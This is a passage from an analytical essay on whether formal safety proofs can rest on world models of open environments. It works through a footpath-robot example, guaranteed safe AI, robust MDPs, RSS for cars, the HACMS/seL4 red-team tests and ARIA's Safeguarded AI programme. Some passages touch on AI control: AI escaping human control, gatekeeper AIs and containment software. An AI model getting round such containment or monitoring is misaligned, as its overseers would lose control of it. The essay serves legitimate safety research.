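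Later measurements give this forecast mixed support. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the directions between examples are similar across independently trained models, even where the positions of the examples differ. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" version. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains, once the measurements are corrected, models still increasingly match in which examples are close neighbours, but the growth in one common measure of overall similarity largely disappears. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from their common architecture.

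Even strong convergence between models would not assure a verifier that their transition functions are correct. Two models may both label a picture as a child beside a parked van but assign different probabilities to the child running out when a robot slows down. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to study convergence in predictions about the effects of actions, which make up a transition function. Models can also converge because they share a gap, for instance if they were all trained on recordings that contain no burst water pipes.

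The big world hypothesis is currently the better-supported description of streets, but it doesn't settle whether a safety proof is possible there. The hypothesis concerns an agent that must handle everything with its own limited memory, while a verifier can use a larger computer and has only one property to prove. To avoid collisions, a robot may not need to know why a pedestrian is crossing, as long as the model gives a reliable upper limit on the pedestrian's speed.

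## The reply that a cautious model is enough

An upper limit on a pedestrian's speed is a model of the pedestrian, although it doesn't predict what the pedestrian will do. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and needs one second to notice something and stop. If nothing on the footpath moves faster than 5 metres per second, the robot covers at most 1.5 metres in that second and anything approaching it covers at most 5. A robot that stops whenever anything comes within 6.5 metres will therefore have stopped by the time anything touches it. The proof doesn't depend on why people approach the robot, how often they do, or whether they have got used to it. It also covers a dog that stays within the speed limit, because the limit applies to anything that moves.

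A cautious model is an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour the environment can show and usually some it cannot. A proof that covers all the allowed behaviours therefore also covers the real ones. The modeller needs only limits that are wide enough, not accurate probabilities or a list of motives.

Wide limits make the robot less useful. If the modeller raises the speed limit to 10 metres per second to include cyclists, the robot has to stop for anything within 11.5 metres, so it would hardly ever move on a busy footpath. It would also have to creep past every parked van in case someone is behind it. The property also doesn't prevent every collision, since a person can still walk into a stationary robot.

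### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach to AI safety that relies on cautious models where accurate ones are out of reach. Three components together give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee: a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. The 17 co-authors include Seshia, Wing and Halpern, who had all written about the difficulty of modelling an environment, so the two sides of this dispute overlap.

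Their formal definition of a world model is broader than an MDP. For each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. In an ordinary MDP or POMDP, each set contains only one distribution. When the modeller knows less, the set is larger, and the proof has to hold for every distribution in it. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

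Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if someone succeeded in building it. The footpath examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the footpath robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A policy trained on recorded trips |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A learned simulator of pedestrians |
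| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A program that proposes causes of people's movements, tested against traffic engineers' models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same causes, each checked by an engineer |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Stopping distances derived from mechanics |
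| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never sends "drive" after "stop" without a reset |

Engineers have written adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing one by hand may be impossible for a system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, so machine learning would have to produce the model. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone, just as predictions in the Game of Life depend on the starting colours of the cells as well as the rules. A single system can use a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

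They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest a nondeterministic model instead, in which the modeller defines a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier checks the specification for every combination. A behaviour in the set can be random, such as stepping in front of the robot with some probability between 0 and 0.05.

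*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research goals, includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities. It acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

### Three answers to the charge that the world is too complex

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex for a sufficiently accurate model, even in principle. They reply first that a model can include uncertainty about itself, and that the guarantee then becomes weaker as the model becomes less reliable. Their example is a bound for a policy proved safe over n steps. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

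(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. A model that is 99.99 per cent likely to be right at each step therefore guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety over the whole period. Raising the guarantee to 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in a million. If the footpath robot makes ten decisions a second, a two-minute trip takes 1,200 steps. The requirement of 0.002 leaves 0.001 per trip for modelling errors, so ε can be at most about 0.0000008. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every modelling error as an accident, but tightening it requires further evidence about which errors are harmless.

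The modeller also has to find ε. It could come from research, cited by Delgrange, in which programs learned world models with measurable error. But that error is measured under the conditions in which the program gathered its data, and people may behave differently later. Some errors are also present from the start rather than arising step by step. If the modeller has wrongly assumed that nobody runs on the footpath, a small error rate measured on quiet mornings does little to reveal the mistake. Including uncertainty in the model makes the guarantee less likely to overstate what the modeller knows, but the modeller still has to work out how much uncertainty to include.

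Dalrymple and colleagues' next answer is that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because many of the most worrying scenarios depend on them. In these scenarios, an AI escapes human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which it could do only if it could predict the consequences of its actions.

This is a good reply to someone who believes the world is too chaotic for any useful prediction. It doesn't show that a verifier can obtain the model, which may exist only in the AI's weights. The work on extracting models from capable agents found that recovering the model is hard once states are hidden or competence is uneven. The AI also has an easier task than the verifier. A burglar needs to know about only one open window and can change plans halfway through, while a proof that nobody can break in has to cover every window in advance. An AI can also be dangerous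 without predicting well. Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe partly because its software predicted her path badly.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the objection applies to every safety method. Any method relies on beliefs about the real world that may be false, and a world model just makes them explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. Testing relies on such beliefs too. In their example, a car drives a million miles safely, but other drivers then get used to it and become more aggressive.

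They are right that testing does not avoid the problem, but testing and proof fail in different ways. A month of supervised trips can reveal hazards that a proof misses because nobody listed them, but it reveals little about an event that happens once in ten years. The word "ensure" also matters, because a company that can't guarantee a collision probability can still reduce it, for instance by sending a staff member along with the robot. Their last answer therefore defends formal models against methods meant to provide a guarantee, but is weaker against methods meant only to lower the risk.

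### Intervals instead of numbers

A robust MDP represents the modeller's uncertainty about transition probabilities by giving each one a set of possible values instead of a single number. A proof must hold for the worst values in these sets. In an interval MDP, the simplest kind, each set is a range of numbers. Suilen and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the probabilities that are worst for the agent.

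Suppose the engineers no longer trust the figures of 0.1 for meetings and 0.01 for collisions. They will say only that a person comes near on 5 to 20 per cent of trips, and that 0.5 to 5 per cent of those meetings end in a collision.

| From | To | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | person near | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| clear | finished | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| person near | collision | 0.005 | 0.05 |
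| person near | finished | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The verifier works backwards from the end of the trip. In "person near", the algorithm first gives each next state its lowest probability, 0.005 and 0.95, which adds up to 0.955. It then hands out the remaining 0.045, starting with the worst next state and stopping at that state's upper limit. Here "collision" takes all of it and reaches 0.05. The worst-case failure probability in "person near" is therefore 0.05. In "clear", the lowest probabilities add up to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 goes to "person near", which reaches 0.2. The worst case for the whole trip is

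0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01,

five times the permitted 0.002, so the proof fails. The best case is 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, and the robot's true collision probability may well be the old 0.001. The verifier has shown only that the engineers don't know enough to certify the robot. If they place no limits on people's behaviour at all, both intervals run from 0 to 1. Nature then picks 1 each time, and the bound is 1. That is true of any robot and useless for choosing between them.

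In larger models where the robot can return to earlier states, the verifier repeats this calculation for every state until the numbers settle. Independent intervals keep this efficient, and they have another advantage. Suilen and colleagues report that, for such intervals, the worst case is the same whether nature must choose each probability once and keep it or may choose again at every step. A proof therefore also covers probabilities that drift within their intervals, as when people get used to the robot or a rival robot learns to give way less often. (This no longer holds in general once the robot can't observe the full state, for example whether a pedestrian is paying attention. The modeller then has to state whether the unknown probabilities can change.)

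The engineers can use this advantage in the footpath example. The model allows at most one meeting per trip, so if they can show that at most 0.2 per cent of meetings end in a collision, the requirement holds even if somebody comes near on every trip. They then don't need to predict how people will respond to a familiar robot, as long as the response changes only how often people come near. If people also become less attentive, the collision interval has to be wide enough to include the effect on collisions.

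Engineers can narrow an interval with data, but this is slow. If meetings occur on up to 20 per cent of trips, the requirement allows a collision in at most 1 per cent of meetings. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the robot needs about 300 meetings in a row without a collision. A robot whose true rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 meetings without one.

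Assuming independence also makes the result more pessimistic. Suppose that by day people come near on 20 per cent of trips and 0.5 per cent of meetings end in a collision, while at night the figures are 5 and 3 per cent. The collision probability is 0.001 by day and 0.0015 at night, both within the limit. If each figure has its own interval, the worst case combines the daytime meeting rate with the night-time collision rate, even though the two never occur together, and the probability rises to 0.006. A verifier can avoid this by checking day and night separately. But for models with general dependencies between probabilities, even evaluating a single policy is NP-hard.

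Intervals don't help with states that nobody listed. Suilen and colleagues' definition fixes the list of states and, for the standard calculation, requires every transition to be either possible throughout the set or impossible throughout it. A robust footpath model that omits dogs gives them probability 0, as the original did. The speed limit did better because it applied to anything that moves, whether or not the modeller had named it.

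### Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesianism

Robust MDPs are one use of imprecise probability, a theory in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits Isaac Levi with the name "credal set" for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and Peter Walley with a general theory of such sets. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members. The usual decision rule is to choose the act with the highest worst-case expected value, which follows from natural axioms about preferences.

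Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses two urns to show why someone might want this. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of one half in both urns, and so values bets on the two urns equally. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn. A credal set can express the difference between the urns. If the chance of red in the unknown urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet that pays 100 for red is worth 30 in the worst case, and so is the same bet on black. For the known urn, both bets are worth 50. Similarly, an interval would show whether the 0.01 in the original footpath model came from 10,000 meetings or from a guess, which the single number can't show.

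Kosoy and Alex Appel extended this idea to agents that learn over time, in a theory they call infra-Bayesianism. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a way to act well when the true environment may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments rather than a complete description of one, and those environments may share only one property, such as that every other bit in a sequence is 0. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* calls the imaginary opponent that picks the worst environment "Murphy". Guarantees are lower limits on expected utility, and the agent does better if its environment is not hostile.

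The theory handles matching pennies, in which A lost every round because no list of hypotheses could contain B's strategy. Let A instead have the single hypothesis that B may show anything. If A shows heads with probability p, Murphy can reduce A's chance of winning to the smaller of p and 1 − p. A does best with p = 1/2, tossing a coin and winning half the rounds on average, whatever B does. But the same hypothesis about pedestrians gives a collision bound of 1, because randomizing doesn't protect the robot from a person who may do anything, so the robot needs a narrower set of possible behaviors.

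An infra-Bayesian agent does not have to start with that set. It gives prior weights to many sets and learns from experience, so it assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave unspecified. These hypotheses are slightly more general than credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that each element of a hypothesis combines a probabilistic part with a constant. The constant tracks value in outcomes that observations have since ruled out, so that the agent's later choices agree with its original plan.

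A hypothesis can also cover some actions and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies a kind of robust MDP in which each hypothesis specifies one recommended action per state and a minimum expected result for that action alone. Every other action may have any possible outcome. For the footpath, such a hypothesis might state that slowing down is reasonably safe and leave open what happens if the robot drives on. This is much easier to write than a full transition function, and it may be all that a cautious robot needs.

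*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies caution to ordinary Bayesian hypotheses. It proposes blocking an action if a hypothesis that is still plausible given the data predicts too high a probability of harm. Suppose the evidence gives a 90 per cent probability to a collision rate of 0.01 per meeting, 9 per cent to 0.03 and 1 per cent to 0.2. The average is about 0.014. A simple cautious rule that ignores hypotheses below 5 per cent would use 0.03, and one with a threshold of 0.5 per cent would use 0.2. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, and no threshold helps if every hypothesis is too optimistic. The results also require enough computing power to approximate the probabilities of the hypotheses.

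### Does the model have to be as clever as the AI?

The interval calculation rejects a footpath robot that may be safe. Seshia and colleagues expected false alarms of this kind from over-approximate models of traffic. To represent uncertainty in learned probabilities, they recommended convex MDPs, a form of robust MDP. These restrict each set of probabilities to a limited range, without relying on a single doubtful number, but the modeller still has to justify the size of the sets. Suilen and colleagues also say that standard robust analysis can be too conservative. One remedy they discuss is to estimate from historical weather records how likely each version of a drone's environment is, and then calculate the probability of a safe flight on a random day. This works for weather because weather doesn't react to the drone.

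The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger objection in an online discussion of guaranteed safe AI. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could build an understandable world model that predicts the world well enough, even with vast amounts of AI labour, and he didn't think caution would help much. For example, if an AI writes software, the world model has to distinguish safe programs from those with hidden security flaws. If it can't, a cautious verifier has to reject every program. Distinguishing them probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

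Joar Skalse, one of the proposal's two lead authors, replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce, so it doesn't have to predict as well as the AI. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting its users. A proof that an AI never copies itself to an external computer might also need only a fairly simple model.

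Greenblatt answered that restricting the variables may not make prediction any easier, because anything in the world can affect them. He compared this to building a program that predicts only the lower-case text of scientific papers, which is as hard as predicting text in general. He also asked for interesting cases that existing tools can't verify but a new world model could. Skalse suggested drug development. A detailed model of the human body might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the AI that designed the chemical has a lot of knowledge that the model leaves out. Such a model would have to cover a narrow subject in depth, whereas a language model covers many subjects shallowly.

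Whether a cautious model is enough depends on whether the modeller can put a limit on the relevant variable without predicting its causes. With a limit on a pedestrian's speed, the modeller doesn't need to predict whether a bus, a quarrel or a dropped hat will make the pedestrian run towards the robot. A bridge engineer can do the same with a maximum load. Greenblatt's example has no such limit, since a security flaw can take countless forms and each depends on the details of the program. Skalse's drug example is closer to Greenblatt's than to the bridge, because nobody yet has a short list of limits that separates harmless molecules from toxic ones. The model would therefore have to predict a great deal about the body.

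In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) stresses that a world model's safety can't be inferred from its accuracy alone. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action, and some persist when the system updates itself. For example, even if the robot's speed limit around pedestrians is correct, it can still hit someone its camera missed.

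### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that people who produce a world model and a proof haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

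He is largely right about the four-state footpath. The proof is one multiplication, and the hard question is whether 5 per cent is the most dangerous rate to expect. A team would learn more by studying how people and robots collide than by refining the arithmetic. With device drivers, however, the assumptions about an operating system are fairly easy to check, while no human reader could trace their consequences across 100,000 lines of code. Moving the problem from the conclusion to the assumptions is worthwhile when the assumptions are easier to judge. Dalrymple and colleagues add that written assumptions give regulators and the public something definite to challenge.

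Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, that machines that make DNA to order should require a proof that the DNA is safe for humans. He considers this far beyond current science, since biologists don't know what much human genetic material does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the idea more modestly, as machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that rejects sequences on a list needs no theory of disease, although a slightly altered sequence might get past it. Elsewhere, the paper describes a hypothetical AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies in full to that version, because it needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

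The same contrast appears in software. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the AI as nondeterministic and proves that the software around it blocks forbidden actions whatever the AI outputs. This works for properties such as sending no data over an unauthorised connection, provided that every effect passes through the verified software. The paper excludes truthfulness, which depends on what the AI's words mean.

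| Property | What the model must contain | Is a cautious model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is never moving when something touches it | Limits on speed and stopping distance, and sensors that detect everything nearby | Yes, if the robot can still do its job |
| The software opens no unauthorised connection | Every route by which data can leave | Yes, if the list of routes is complete |
| A DNA machine makes no sequence on a given list | The list | Yes |
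| At most 0.002 collisions per trip | Narrow limits on how people behave near the robot | Only with good data or a very safe robot |
| A DNA machine makes nothing harmful | How any sequence could affect a living body | Not with current biology |
| A chatbot's advice never harms anyone | What each user will do with the advice, and what follows | No |

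## The reply that the environment can be restricted until a model fits

A company that can't limit how people behave can still choose where and when its robot works. Suppose people come near the delivery robot on 5 per cent of trips at midday, but on 30 per cent when the school lets out. If 1 per cent of meetings end in a collision, the collision probability per trip is 0.0005 at midday and 0.003 in the afternoon. Only the midday figure is below the required limit of 0.002. The company can therefore certify the robot for midday and keep it in the depot when school ends, so that the proof doesn't depend on the behaviour of schoolchildren, which its engineers still can't predict.

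### Operational design domains

The car industry calls such a set of conditions an operational design domain. Guidance from the University of York takes its definition from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. The domain is the set of conditions that a vehicle is designed to handle, which can include limits on place, weather and time of day. The developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. If the evidence of safety is too weak, the developer may have to restrict the domain further.

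A domain can still be very wide. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all hours and speed limits, in any rain or fog. The main limits are that the cars must stay within a mapped area and may not drive without a human when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The entries describe roads, weather and places, and none limits what pedestrians or other drivers may do, so the domain alone does not answer the objections about modelling people.

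Waymo and its regulators have narrowed the domain several times in 2026. In April the company recalled 3,791 cars because their software might slow them down and then drive them into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits while it worked on a fuller remedy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks after 1 October, three of them on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its domain to keep cars away from such closures. California then barred the driverless cars from all its freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic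 control* (2026) reports that Waymo also stopped freeway driving elsewhere in the United States.

Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, and Waymo reports far fewer crashes with pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles than human drivers have. But the episode illustrates a difficulty with restricting a domain. A car can stay off freeways by comparing its position with a map, but to stay out of a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago, it has to recognise the closure, which these cars had failed to do.

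### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers can build restrictions into a proof by assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof has the form "if the environment does A, the system does B", and it promises nothing when A fails. The same method can divide a system into parts, each with its own contract. The footpath robot, which needs one second to notice something and stop, might have these three:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
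|---|---|---|
| Camera | Daylight, no rain and a clear view | It reports anything within 6.5 metres in at most 0.2 seconds |
| Controller | Reports arrive within 0.2 seconds | It sends a stop command at most 0.1 seconds later |
| Brakes | Dry, level ground | The robot stands still at most 0.7 seconds after the command |

The camera's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, so the final theorem doesn't need that assumption. The assumptions about light, weather and ground remain, along with the limit of 5 metres per second on anything that approaches. If they all hold, the robot has stopped by the time anything touches it. If the company later fits different brakes, it only has to prove the brake contract again.

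A contract can also cover the rival robot B. If B's manufacturer guarantees that B never exceeds 5 metres per second, whatever it learns, robot A's verifier does not need a model of how B learns, but pedestrians and cyclists offer no such guarantee.

In logic, "if A, then B" is also true when A never holds. Engineers who assume that nobody ever comes near can prove that a robot with no brakes never hits anyone. The value of the theorem therefore depends on how often A is true. Suppose a cyclist faster than 5 metres per second appears on one trip in 200. In the worst case, every such trip ends in a collision, so the bound on the collision probability is 0.005 per trip, even though the proof excludes every collision while A holds. If barriers at both ends of the path reduce these encounters to one trip in 1,000, the bound falls to 0.001 and the robot meets its requirement. The barriers make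 the footpath more like the model, and the company can check that they work by counting fast cyclists.

### Manheim's provably safe car

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* (2024), David Manheim replies to critics who think proofs are useless for physical systems that operate among people. His proposal starts with a verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system on which all other software depends. He takes failure rates for the sensors from ordinary reliability engineering. He then relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for what a car must do to avoid causing an accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the car technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A neural network can do the driving, while a simpler verified program blocks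 any action that would break the rules.

Under one rule, a car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian even if it accelerates for its whole response time before braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, has a response time of half a second, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 6. It covers 5.25 metres before it brakes, reaches 11 metres per second and needs another 10.1 metres to stop. With the 50-centimetre margin, it must keep at least about 15.8 metres from a pedestrian standing in its path. Like the delivery robot's stopping distance, this distance doesn't depend on why the pedestrian is there.

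If someone on the pavement suddenly turns and steps out 8 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time and, in the worst case the rule allows for, hits them at about 34 kilometres per hour. This doesn't violate the theorem on a main road, because the pedestrian is held responsible. In a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, RSS requires more caution. Manheim lists the assumptions: other road users obey the law, no pedestrian jumps out away from a crossing, no meteor or lightning strikes the car, and the sensors are correct. He added several after readers objected. His post originally said that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong, and he changed "have" to "cause". The proof can then leave out much of human misbehaviour, because collisions that other people cause no longer count against the car.

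The fatal crash in Tempe suggests that the assumption about sensors matters as much as the one about the law. RSS requires a car to brake even for a pedestrian without priority if that person entered the road at a safe distance, but Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, although the sensors had detected her. For the theorem to have protected her, the assumption that the sensors are correct would have to cover the software that interprets their signals. A camera's failure rate doesn't measure how often that software is wrong. Tom Dietterich, commenting on the post, made a broader objection about recognising novelty, which the next section examines.

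Another commenter expected the verified program either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly, or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part, but replied that most of the rules amount to simple checks of speed and distance. That is plausible for keeping clear of the car in front, but such checks would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed lanes, where they hit nothing and could have kept every required distance. A third reader asked who causes a crash on ice that the city should have cleared, which the equations don't determine.

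Manheim defends the narrow claim with a comparison to computer security. Verified code doesn't stop a fraudster from talking an employee out of a password, but it still removes a whole class of attacks, and insisting on solving fraud first would only delay that benefit. He also argues that demanding no harm at all, whoever causes it, leads towards an AI with enough power to control everyone. Nor do we expect human drivers to avoid every person who leaps into the road. This is a good defence of the theorem as stated. But city officials deciding whether to admit the cars also want to know how many people they will hit, whoever is to blame, and that number depends on how often people break the rules.

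### HACMS and seL4

Conditional proofs have done well against people trying to defeat them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, had researchers rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. Before the work began, a red team of professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code to try to break in. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take over the quadcopter in flight.

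The researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties of it:

- The code is free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit to run programs of their own.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

Jamming the radio does not violate the third property, because a jammed message never arrives. One of the project's tools, AGREE, checked properties of the whole system using assume-guarantee contracts between components. The red team then had another six weeks, again with the full source code, and failed to break in.

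In the next, harder test, the quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4, a verified microkernel that keeps programs on the same machine apart. One partition held the security-critical code, and the other held an unverified camera application running on Linux. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way. This time the red team started with full administrator control of the Linux partition. After six weeks they had not escaped from it or disrupted either vehicle. In one flight they destroyed the camera application, and the quadcopter kept flying normally.

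The central proof shows that seL4's C code behaves exactly as specified. According to Fisher and colleagues, the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. In that time, the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Fisher and colleagues similarly report that testers found bugs in the hardware model and unverified front end of CompCert, a verified compiler, but none in its verified middle stages.

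seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be right, and devices that write directly to memory must behave. The proof of confidentiality does not cover timing, so an attacker might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. HACMS likewise assumed correct hardware and excluded attacks that required physical access. The proofs also say nothing about whether the person holding the credentials is honest. If a thief steals them, the third property guarantees that the quadcopter will act on the thief's commands.

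HACMS needed no model of attackers' goals or reasoning because its proofs allowed for any message. Even under this worst-case assumption, the vehicle could still fly. This worked because a remote attack had to come through channels that the engineers had designed, whereas a pedestrian can approach the delivery robot from any direction without using an interface. The last phase of HACMS did add one physical restriction, a verified program that overrides other software to keep the vehicle inside a set area. This enforces part of an operational design domain, but the vehicle still has to know where it is.

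### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to extend such guarantees to physical systems, in a programme first directed by David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed using advanced AI to help people build a "gatekeeper", a second AI that would assess an autonomous agent's effects on the real world and keep the agent within agreed limits for a given application. The intended uses were in business and in safety-critical work such as running energy networks. ARIA planned to demonstrate the idea in at least one narrow domain, so even this ambitious programme relied on restricting the environment.

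In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to receive £18 million for specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, so the programme would broaden its verification tools instead. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He cited as precedent HACMS, which had been led by Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's incoming chief executive.

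ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the original aim was to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, but ARIA says the pace of progress has since ruled this out.

Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, set out the new programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), published in May. She writes that the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international consensus on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The work now starts with cybersecurity, where she sees an urgent need and unusually strong potential. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

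None of these reasons is a finding that open environments cannot be modelled. ARIA cancelled the larger physical projects before they could test the question, so the change of course is not evidence either way. The smaller projects continued, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. A sceptic can fairly point out that the programme now begins where environments have written interfaces. Dalrymple explained this order by saying that results come faster in information technology and that time is short.

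Ammann's list of later applications still includes physical and social systems, such as energy, transport, medical devices, robots among people and epidemiology. She says verification of scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems or economies may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, which is close to the "relative consistency" that Smith asked for.

### What a restricted domain costs

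The international standard *Road Vehicles* (2023), which specifies how to describe an operational design domain, calls the domain of a fully automated car "unlimited" because such a car can drive anywhere. General-purpose AI agents are the software equivalent. People value them for handling tasks that the developer never listed, involving websites, files and colleagues that the developer has never seen. An agent restricted to balancing a power grid may be very useful, but it can't also plan a clinical trial until somebody has written a model and a safety specification for clinical trials, which is the preparation that users of a general agent want to avoid.

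A company that accepts these limits may also lose customers to one that doesn't. The original Safeguarded AI plan was to address this by building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Without that consensus, a verified controller can protect the grid it runs but can't restrain the unrestricted agents other people use. Ammann's programme has therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with software that can withstand attacks by those agents.

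## Can a system notice that its model no longer applies?

All three replies depend on detecting when the model stops being true. A learned model of pedestrians goes out of date as people get used to the robot. A cautious model that assumes nobody moves faster than 5 metres per second gives no protection against a cyclist riding at 10. A company that allows its robot out only in dry weather needs the robot to recognise rain. In each case the proof remains valid but no longer covers what is happening on the footpath. People there are protected only if the robot detects in time that the model no longer applies and has a safe response.

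Engineers use runtime monitors to check during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) explains that conditional proofs need monitors because a verifier can't confirm assumptions about the environment until that environment is fixed. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a deployed vehicle must also work out what a change means for safe operation.

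### Assumptions that a system can check

Seshia and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could define all the variables of a busy street, propose building the model around what the system can observe. Their method, introspective environment modelling, searches for assumptions sufficient to guarantee the safety specification that the system can also check efficiently while it runs. Ideally the designer would use the weakest sufficient assumptions, but these may be hard to check or to explain to a human operator, so the designer may have to accept stronger ones.

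The footpath robot's speed limit is an assumption of this kind. As in the earlier calculation, the robot must react while a cyclist riding at 10 metres per second is at least 11.5 metres away. A camera with a range of 6.5 metres would detect the cyclist too late. With a range of 20 metres, the robot has about 0.7 seconds to establish that the cyclist is exceeding the limit, which it can do without recognising a bicycle or predicting where the rider is going.

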